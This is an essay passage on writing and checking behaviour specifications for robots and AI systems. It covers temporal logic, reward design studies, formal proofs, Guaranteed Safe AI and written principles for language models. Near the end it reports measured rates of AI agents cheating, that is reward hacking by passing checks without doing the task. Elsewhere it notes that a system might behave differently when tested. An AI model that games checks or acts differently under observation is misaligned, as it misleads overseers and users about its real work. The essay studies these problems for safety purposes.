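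Half of the 2021 class also misread "until". In LTL, "A until B" requires B to happen eventually, but they thought it allowed B never to happen. A designer with the same misconception might write "stand still until someone gives a command", and the formula would reject a robot that stands still forever because no command ever comes.

Other people misread a formula that says that whenever a red light is on, it must be off at the next step and on again at the step after that. They took it to describe a light that blinks for ever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies it.

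*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) points out that users who cannot write temporal logic may still be able to judge whether an execution is acceptable and explain their concerns in ordinary language. It proposes asking these users about executions and learning the formula from their answers. It is particularly useful to show them a trajectory that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects, because the answer eliminates one of the two.

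### What happens when experts tune a reward

Designers of reward functions usually train a controller, watch how it behaves and adjust the weights. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers in the field how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams who described their process had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers they examined closely gave the full reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt, all of which an outsider would need to check the specification.

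Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience do this for an hour. More than half were doctoral students. The task was set in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and a learning algorithm and its settings.

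The researchers then calculated the best possible behaviour under each submitted reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards led to the intended behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47 per cent did. The other 53 per cent failed to specify the task, even though doing so involved only four numbers.

The main cause was that people graded each state by how good it seemed and forgot that the agent adds up the grades. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry and −1 for being both. Under this reward the best plan is to stay at the water and drink for ever, even though the order of the grades looks reasonable.

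The same thing can happen with a walking score. ManiSkill's score gives 0.5 per step to a robot that stands still and 1 to a perfect walker. That is sensible for grading a single moment, but over 1,000 steps standing still earns 500 points, more than a perfect walk that ends in a fall after 400 steps.

Trial and error also fits a reward to the algorithm used to test it. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier abandoned a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. Their threshold for "clearly better" was fairly low, at an average of four more well-fed steps per 200-step episode, but some differences were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored about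 1,000.

They also compared 5,196 reward functions by computer. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the two rankings of the rewards had a correlation of only 0.07. This is partly expected, because the discount factor affects which behaviour is best. But changing only the learning rate, which has no effect on the goal, gave a correlation of 0.11. A designer who watches one trained robot walk well has therefore tested a combination of reward, algorithm and settings, and the same reward may produce a different gait with a different algorithm.

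### Measuring agreement with human preferences

It is possible to check a reward function without training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to compare pairs of trajectories and then count how often the reward function ranks each pair the same way. If neither the person nor the reward function calls any pair a tie, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

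(agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs)

The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. In the driving example, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4 points, so the reward function ranks this driver above a parked car. Suppose a person prefers the parked car but agrees with the rest of the ranking. Five of the six pairs match and one does not, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

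Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people tune rewards. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All could see how their weights scored pairs of clips that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient. Controllers trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

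The comparison is small. In the group of five, the average and the standard error were both 0.20, which is only possible if one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four hardly worked at all. One more success would have roughly doubled that group's average. The work was still slow with the coefficient, taking an average of 44 adjustments of the weights, compared with 50 without it.

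A high coefficient applies only to the trajectories that somebody compared, and training may produce behaviour unlike any of them. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* examines the same weakness in learned rewards.

### A safety proof that exposed the simulator

Engineers can also find mistakes by comparing two descriptions of the same system. The ABZ 2025 case study, a shared challenge for formal methods researchers, concerns a neural network that drives a car on a highway. It came with a written specification and a simulator called highway-env. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) modelled the single-lane part of the specification mathematically and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following certain rules about when to brake will never hit the car in front. When they applied those rules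 to networks in the simulator, they found several inconsistencies between the simulator and the specification.

| Subject | Specification or model | Simulator | How they found the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "brake" command | Slows any moving car | Lowers a target speed, so the car may speed up | By examining the supplied controllers |
| Braking force | May be less than the maximum | Always the maximum | By investigating crashes |
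| The car in front | May brake hard at any time | Rarely does | By investigating crashes |
| Time | Continuous | Advances in steps | From crashes that the proof ruled out |

Because of the first difference, the proof did not apply to the supplied controllers. A car travelling at 10 with a target speed of 20 would respond to "brake" by lowering its target to 15 and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues therefore changed the simulator's settings and trained a new network whose brake command did slow the car.

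A verifier then found 14,917 regions of states in which the new network could break the braking rules. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. The car in front had seldom made an emergency stop during training, and the network had learned to rely on full braking force. When the researchers tested it with weaker brakes and a car in front that stopped suddenly, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 trials. With a monitor that replaced unsafe choices, it never crashed.

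They trained a second network with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test drives without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 regions where the network could break the rules, and simulations started in those regions led to 4,852 crashes under the simulator's default traffic. In 181 cases, the car crashed even with maximum braking, which the theorem had ruled out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes, and they disappeared with finer steps.

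When two descriptions disagree in this way, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct because the written specification supported it, and they acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong. Comparing the descriptions also can't reveal a requirement that both leave out.

### Checking "walks upright"

The following specification of upright walking uses conditions from earlier sections, plus a minimum speed:

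- Tilt: the torso always leans less than 0.60 radians.
- Recovery: whenever the lean reaches 0.30 radians, it drops below that within half a second and stays there for a second.
- Contact: at least one foot is always on the ground.
- Alternation: in every second, each foot is at some moment the only one on the ground.
- Speed: the robot moves forward at 0.4 m/s or more, averaged over any two seconds.

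One way to test the specification is to have people decide which trajectories should pass and which should fail, and then have a computer evaluate the formula on each.

| Trajectory | Should it pass? | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady walk at 1 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| Shove to 0.35 radians, quick step, recovery | Yes | Yes |
| Running | No | No (contact) |
| Walk with a two-second stop to let someone by | Yes | No (alternation and speed) |
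| Lopsided walk with the same foot always in front | No | Yes |
| Walk with a constant sideways lean of 0.29 radians | No | Yes |

The specification is therefore too strict about stopping and too loose about symmetry and lean. Expert recordings alone could not have revealed that it was too loose, so the test also needs bad examples. The test still misses any behaviour nobody thought to include, and it inherits mistakes in the human verdicts, as when race-walking judges cannot see that both of a walker's feet have briefly left the ground.

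**2. Checking for trivial satisfaction.** The engineer evaluates the formula on a robot that does nothing, one that lies on the floor and one that hangs from a gantry. They also count how often the condition in each "whenever" clause came true. If the robot never leans as far as 0.30 radians in any test, every trajectory satisfies the recovery clause, but this is no evidence that the robot can recover. They test very short recordings too, because some software may accept a requirement whose deadline falls after the recording ends. These checks would not catch the lopsided walk, which satisfies the formula by actually walking.

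**3. Searching for the strangest trajectory that passes.** Like the participant who imagined a suicidal robot, the engineer can look for unwanted behaviour that the formula allows. One way is to train a controller to satisfy the formula while moving as differently as possible from recorded good walks, and then watch the result. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people a varied set of trajectories that only just pass, which can be generated automatically using STL's robustness score. That would turn up the 0.29-radian lean, which is close to a written limit, but it could easily miss the lopsided walk, because no clause sets a limit on asymmetry. The search for unusual movement has a better chance of finding the lopsided walk, provided that the measure of difference includes the position of the feet.

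The search should also vary the surroundings, including simple ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looked for road scenes that would expose a bad driving reward, and one scene that led to a crash was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. A search can miss a fault, so finding nothing strange is weak evidence that the specification is sound.

**4. The engineer removes one clause at a time**, repeats the search after each removal, and looks at what has become acceptable. Without the contact clause, a running gait passes. Without the right-foot half of the alternation clause, a robot can pass by stepping forward with its right foot and dragging the left one after it. Removing the tilt clause may change nothing, because few robots could lean beyond 0.60 radians and return below 0.30 within half a second.

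A robot that walks bent double, with its torso horizontal, breaks both the tilt and the recovery clauses but can meet the other three. If the engineer removes only one of the two, the other still rejects this walk, so the engineer might conclude that neither is needed. With both deleted, the specification would accept the walk. Removing clauses also doesn't show whether the specification is missing one.

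All four checks have to be repeated after any repair to the specification, because a repair can introduce a new fault. For example, requiring each foot to pass the other in every stride would exclude the lopsided walk, but it would also exclude a sideways step that a robot takes to recover from a shove.

### Is there a full specification to find?

The checks might go on producing new clauses indefinitely. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, an American research company that does formal verification, argues that this is normal. It describes verifying another compiler as expensive rather than difficult, because people know what a compiler should do. Nobody has a precise and coherent specification of a web browser, however, and the article argues that no such specification can be written for most systems.

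Its main example is the PDF document format, which has a published standard and many working readers. Real documents often break the standard, and each reader repairs them in its own way, so for most files in a large collection nobody can say whether they are good or bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification that matched neither what existing readers do nor what the company thought they should do. When asked whether a specification should allow some unusual behaviour, clients often replied that they had never thought about it. If a client has never thought about it, the designer cannot recover a complete intention by asking better questions, because the client has not formed one yet.

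According to the article, useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple, easy to reason about, clear about the system's boundaries, widely agreed upon and stable when the system changes. A gait formula can be simple, but agreement is harder, as shown by the dispute over how much flight to allow in race walking. Stability is also harder because most of the thresholds change with the robot's body.

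Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, accept much of the difficulty but draw a different conclusion. They ask whether to specify a cleaning robot's work by its actions, by the kinds of dirt to remove or by how the room should look afterwards. In their view, engineers need a precise description of the desired behaviour at virtually every stage, and they propose building better languages and shared vocabularies for objects, actions and risks. Safety is a practical reason to make the effort. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who says that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

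Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing program called Hypothesis, prefers to test software without a full specification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes four levels: properties that should always or never hold, a specification of everything the system does, the program itself, and the real world. Every gap between these levels can hide an error. Hypothesis tests properties directly on the program by generating random inputs and checking whether a property fails. He argues that a proof based on a model of the world and a safety specification only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He supports formal verification as one method among several.

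Some useful properties of a robot's walk can be tested without defining a good walk. For instance, swapping left and right in the starting pose and the command should produce the mirror image of the original walk. An engineer can test this on thousands of random commands, and a controller that always kept its left foot in front would fail.

Partial properties can also be enough for a proof. The highway theorem covers only the distance to one other car, and it is useful even though it leaves out comfort and fuel. Using partial properties as the entire training target is much riskier, because training, unlike a sensible programmer, does not fill in what they leave out.

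## Specifying behaviour beyond locomotion

An upright gait is hard to define, but easier to define than many other goals. The quantities that matter are physical, and a simulator computes all of them. A stride takes about a second, so a short recording usually shows how well a controller walks. The worst failure is a fall, which anyone can see. People also agree about most walks, though race-walking coaches and chip developers disagree about a few hundredths of a second of flight.

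"Do not harm bystanders" has none of these advantages. The designer of a humanoid robot that delivers parcels on a busy pavement might want to add it to the specification of upright walking.

### From falling over to causing harm

The designer could start with quantities that sensors can measure and write an ordinary temporal-logic formula:

always ( f < F and ( if d < 1 then v < 0.3 ) )

Here f is the force of any contact with a person, F the limit on that force, d the distance to the nearest person in metres and v the robot's speed in metres per second. Such limits are useful, but force, distance and speed are only stand-ins for harm. A push that a teenager hardly notices may break an older person's hip, so no single value of F suits everyone. A robot can also satisfy the formula while standing in front of a fire exit, or may violate it by catching a falling child.

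A better formula would need a model of people. PhoneBot's simulator only has to predict the movements of one robot on a flat floor. A simulator for the delivery robot would also have to predict how strangers react to the robot and how badly a collision would hurt each of them.

Harm can also come long after its cause. If the robot leaves a parcel on a ramp, somebody may trip over it an hour later. At fifty steps a second, that is 180,000 time steps, compared with 30 in Atasever and colleagues' gait formulas. By then the robot is several streets away, so nobody watching it would see the failure.

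Some harms don't show up in a recording. Suppose the robot blocks a bus door and a passenger misses the last bus. The video shows someone standing at a bus stop, and to recognise the harm, a viewer has to know what would have happened without the robot.

Viewers would also disagree about whether it is harmful to film a passer-by's face, frighten a dog or make someone step into the gutter. Researchers could train a reward model on people's comparisons of clips, but where viewers disagreed, the model would only reflect how many took each side. The people who rate the clips are also unlikely to be the pedestrians affected.

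These difficulties affect every later step. In training, a robot that loses points whenever someone is within a metre could learn to swing its arms so wildly that everyone keeps away. For a proof, the designer would have to state the worst that a pedestrian might do. In validation, people would disagree about whether many of the robot's trajectories should count as passing the test.

### Harm as a difference from what would have happened

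Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offer a mathematical definition of harm as a starting point. It uses a causal model, a set of equations from which one can calculate what would have happened if some event had been different. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. The model also contains a default utility, which represents what is normal in that situation. An action causes harm if two conditions hold:

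- The outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- Some other action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a van is about to hit a bystander. The robot can push the person gently out of the way and bruise them, shove them hard and break their arm, or do nothing. The table applies the definition to these options, using invented utilities and two possible defaults.

| Action | Utility of the outcome | Harm if the default is 1? | Harm if the default is 0.2? |
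|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 0.9 | No | No |
| Hard shove | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Nothing | 0.2 | Yes | No |

A default of 1 is the utility of an ordinary day without injury, and it makes the robot responsible for rescuing people. A default of 0.2 is the utility the person would have had if the robot hadn't been there. It removes the duty to rescue, but it also lets the robot break an arm for no reason. Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on which other actions the robot could have taken. If it could have shouted a warning and the person would have jumped clear unhurt, the gentle push becomes harmful under the default of 1.

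The definition makes the question precise, but the designer still has to supply the utilities, the default and the alternatives, and these are what people disagree about. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the definition would be hard to apply in a complex model of the world.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The definition is part of a larger proposal. "Guaranteed Safe AI" is Dalrymple and colleagues' name for a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee has three components:

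- The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. Using a set allows for risks whose probabilities nobody knows.
- The safety specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to a controller in a given world model. The number could be the probability that a delivery hurts nobody.
- The verifier calculates that number or proves a bound on it.

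The pendulum proofs in an earlier section have the same structure, with equations of motion, Lyapunov conditions and a program that checks them. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to systems that act among people, such as self-driving cars and household robots. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence, because it relies on conditions in use being similar to those in the tests. Testers can miss a rare failure that an attacker later finds, and an advanced system might behave differently when it detects a test.

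The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate how to allow for errors in it. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the delivery robot's model had an error rate of one in a million per step, a proof that a one-hour trip is certain to be safe would guarantee only about an 84 per cent chance of safety. The actual chance may be much higher, since a modelling error doesn't always hurt someone, but the proof cannot show that.

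Dalrymple and colleagues say in ordinary words that a household robot should do the chores, move safely around people and ensure that no harm comes to them. Someone would still have to turn this specification into mathematics.

### Where the specification would come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The last column below applies their levels to the delivery robot.

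| Level | Source of the specification | Possible version for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | Human judges follow their intuitions | People watch deliveries and rate them |
| 2 | An AI system interprets ordinary language | A language model applies "do not harm bystanders" |
| 3 | People write formulas for limited properties | Limits on force, distance and speed |
| 4 | Logic, with neural networks for some concepts | The same limits, with a network that recognises people |
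| 5 | AI systems write the parts and people audit them all | A rulebook for pavements, checked rule by rule |
| 6 | People write formulas for comprehensive properties | A full formal definition of harm |
| 7 | A complete account of what people might want in any context | Also covers when a delivery is worth a small risk |

The hand-written gait formulas belong at level 3. Moving up from there is difficult because "harm" is vague, and a measurable substitute may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the substitute. The delivery robot that frightens people away is an example of this problem, known as Goodhart's law. A specification for a strong optimiser therefore has to be more accurate than one for a weak optimiser.

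One response is to make the specification cautious, so that meeting it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, a designer could forbid the robot to come within two metres of anyone. The designer then doesn't have to decide exactly which close encounters are harmful, but the robot may be unable to use a narrow pavement. Another response is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its components, as Seshia and colleagues recommended for self-driving cars.

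Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. A robot with an unlimited reward for keeping people at a distance can always gain by scaring them further away, but if it only has to keep them two metres away, it gains nothing more once it has done so. They expect better AI to help write specifications, for instance by proposing them and finding cases on which two candidates differ. They point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of the goal, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs.

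### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can ever capture harm completely. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all situations are harmful, someone who knows nothing else about a situation has 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Let O be the true classification of situations and I the information in the specification. The theorem is

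I(O; I) < H(O)

H(O) is the entropy of the true classification, and I(O; I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. In Young's proof, harm is external to the specification, so O contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine O fully, which contradicts this.

Whether the theorem holds depends on what "external" means. Suppose a robot can meet only four situations, all equally common, and a panel ruled two of them harmful before anyone wrote a specification. H(O) is then 1 bit. An engineer who copies the four rulings into a table removes all of that uncertainty, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The theorem holds only if "external" means that the specification always leaves some harm undetermined, and in that case the proof assumes its conclusion.

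The conclusion may still be right in practice. A robot on a pavement meets an unlimited variety of situations, and people's views of harm differ and change. Young gives the example of a medical system that must choose between treating five moderately injured patients and one severely injured patient. More data about injuries wouldn't settle which choice does less harm. Young concedes that others could challenge the assumptions, that the yes-or-no classification ignores degrees of harm, and that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm.

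Even if the theorem were sound, it would not rule out useful partial specifications. Young proposes measuring safety as I(O; I) divided by H(O), where a lower ratio means a more dangerous system. Suppose a robot has eight equally common options, four harmless and four harmful.

| What the specification permits | Ratio | Can an obedient robot cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| One harmless option | 0.14 | No |
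| All four harmless options and one harmful one | 0.55 | Yes |

The cautious specification has the lower ratio because it misclassifies three harmless options, but those mistakes hurt nobody. The ratio counts forbidding something harmless and permitting something harmful as the same kind of error. The argument is still a reason not to call a robot "proved harmless" when the proof covers only a list of hazards. The cautious robot may also be unable to help when a van is coming.

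### Can a guarantee cover the real world?

A good specification still needs a good world model, and critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone can build one for the most serious risks. A proof about a spacecraft's landing software can rule out programming errors but not a torn parachute. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body, and proving that a chatbot's answer is harmless would require knowing who will read it and what they will do. Even with good equations, the initial data may be impossible to collect. Someone who receives a valid proof about a machine also can't easily check that it applies to the machine in front of them.

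Supporters reply that engineers already build reliable things with approximate models. Bridge designers have equations, tables of materials and rules that they trust within known limits. An AI system could design a bridge and supply a proof that the design follows every rule, which anyone could check without trusting the designer. Supporters also want to build new systems so that proofs are feasible, rather than verify existing ones. Their first targets are narrower than the critics' examples. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require a proof that every other sequence is safe. They also suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, which would make it harder to swap or alter a machine after someone has verified it.

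However, the rules for bridges work partly because the people who apply them want the bridge to stand. An optimiser that searched for a weak bridge among the designs that follow every rule might well find one, and its proof of compliance would be valid. A proof over all inputs cannot fix a rule that permits a bad design, though supporters are right that it prevents an attacker from exploiting an input that testing missed.

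Protecting a system is also easier than protecting everyone else from it. An engineer can analyse a program and the attacker's options to prove that the program resists certain attacks. But to prove that the program never damages another computer, the engineer would need a description of every computer it might reach, including faults nobody has found. The bystander requirement has the same problem, with people in place of computers.

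Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by noting that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. Writing these assumptions down in a world model lets regulators and the public challenge them. This is an advantage over a developer's private judgement, though writing an assumption down doesn't make it true. They add that if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world it acts in well enough to predict it. That may be so, but the system's predictions could come from a network that no person can read. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and readability may conflict when the model has to include people.

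### The programme in Britain

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through a programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and ends in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

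The programme has since changed course twice. It first dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into software tools. It then cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main application. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

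Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason for the change: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Her list of possible applications still includes robots in human environments, but the new projects concern software and hardware, which engineers can describe far more exactly than a pavement.

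Interest in the approach extends beyond Britain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design". One strand of this work would turn part of what a network has learned into verified code, which is possible only for knowledge that someone can write out as a program. For example, a physicist can usually program a method for steering a rocket, but not the way they recognise their own mother.

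### Why cheaper proofs don't supply the specification

The effort required to write proofs has limited formal verification for decades. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) recounts that verifying the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI has begun to reduce this effort. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. The models received the specification with each task.

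Engineers have also used AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data. This requirement is short and valuable, but a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. As Dalrymple points out in the ARIA interview, it is harder to get a wrong program past a proof checker that covers every possible file than past a set of test files. However, the checker doesn't help if the requirement is too loose.

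Some problems in mathematics are already precisely stated. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part exactly ½. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The statement takes only a few lines of Lean, while the proof ran to 17 million. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

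Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says for more than a century and a half, so they could state it in Lean without deciding what it ought to say or weighing one person's interests against another's. They still had to check that the Lean statement matched the usual one. This is also validation, but it is easy because the statement uses standard definitions that have been tested in many other theorems. Validating a specification of "harm" is harder because there is no comparable definition to start from.

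Making proofs easier to produce can still help someone write a specification. A designer could check whether the current draft allows the robot to block a fire exit, get an answer in minutes and revise the draft. But someone has to think of the fire exit and decide that blocking it is wrong. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme therefore also funds tools that help people state their goals and find counterexamples, and research on how the people affected should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

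### Written principles for language models

Developers of language models mostly describe how a model should behave in ordinary language rather than formulas, in documents they call constitutions or model specifications. During training, the principles in these documents influence which answers get a high score, and another language model often does the scoring. This approach is close to level 2 in the table above.

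Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts and gaps in such documents. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user has to address a company's board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A model can follow the instruction or give sound business advice, but it can't fully do both.

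Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of these scores. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. Some divergence is expected, because models from different companies follow different documents. The more informative test used five OpenAI models, which share a specification. Three language models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with the specification. Answers judged ambiguous count as failures in the table.

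| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all fail, there may be no answer that complies, though a fault shared by the models could also explain it. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found principles that contradict each other. In other scenarios, very different answers all passed, so the document was too loose to show which was best. The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

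The judges often disagreed. Each pair reached the same verdict about 70 per cent of the time, and the three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principle. People may also misread what a temporal-logic formula allows, but a computer checking the formula will always give the same verdict on the same trajectory. Applying a written principle doesn't guarantee that consistency, although the principle can cover situations that nobody could put into a formula.

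### Passing the check without doing the task

Developers also train and test models on tasks with automatic grading. A coding task, for example, might count as complete when the program passes a set of tests. This criterion is clear and easy to apply, but it has the weaknesses of any reward function. Exploiting them is a form of specification gaming that AI researchers often call "reward hacking". According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the AI safety company Gray Swan traces this behaviour to training, where a model rewarded whenever its work passes a check may find ways to pass without doing the task.

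In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

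The low rates show that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour without a formal definition of every task. But Gray Swan notes that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 100 a day and had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating at each, it would cheat at least once on 55 per cent of days. The measurement also covers only loopholes that Gray Swan knew how to detect.

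Loopholes also make test results harder to interpret. NIST (2025) points out that when a model finds an unintended solution, the test may no longer measure what its designers think it measures, and models that respect the intention are at a disadvantage. A high score may reflect skill at the task or skill at finding loopholes, just as Sims's creatures could reach a good average speed by toppling over.

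### Acting without a complete definition

If nobody can write a full definition of harm, one option is to specify only narrow hazards. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted place. The best evidence for this option comes from software. In a project run by the American defence research agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017, engineers built verified flight-control software, including some for a helicopter that carries people, and expert attackers could not break it. For the delivery robot, limits on force and on speed near people would prevent many injuries but would not address the parcel on the ramp. Training the robot on these limits alone would also encourage it to exploit whatever they leave out.

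A robot could instead learn what people want and remain uncertain about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats this as a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to ask. Suppose that squeezing past a pedestrian scores 1 point if the person doesn't mind and −10 if they do, waiting scores 0, and asking first subtracts 0.1. If the robot is 80 per cent sure that the person doesn't mind, squeezing past scores −1.2 points on average and asking first scores 0.7, so it asks.

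If the robot is 99.9 per cent sure, squeezing past is worth 0.99 points and asking only 0.90, so it doesn't ask. The method protects the pedestrian only while the robot's confidence is justified. It also has the problems of reward learning, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, and it needs a correct model of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. In its basic form, the game has one human player. On a pavement, that is probably the robot's owner, whose wishes may conflict with those of the people it passes.

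The remaining option is human judgement. People can recognise harms that nobody listed, and they can take responsibility for disputed decisions. Young favours keeping people in charge of systems that recognise their own uncertainty. But people are slow, and they miss what they can't see, as the race-walking experiment showed. Ammann observes that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams once wrote in months, so nobody can review all of it line by line.

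The right option depends partly on how much time there is. A robot that is about to knock someone over has a few hundredths of a second, so a fixed limit has to trigger its response. That response has to keep the robot from falling on anyone, which cutting the power alone would not do. A robot choosing between a crowded street and a longer route has time to ask its operator. The robot and its operator should not decide alone whether it may film the people it passes, and the people who use the street can settle that before the first delivery.
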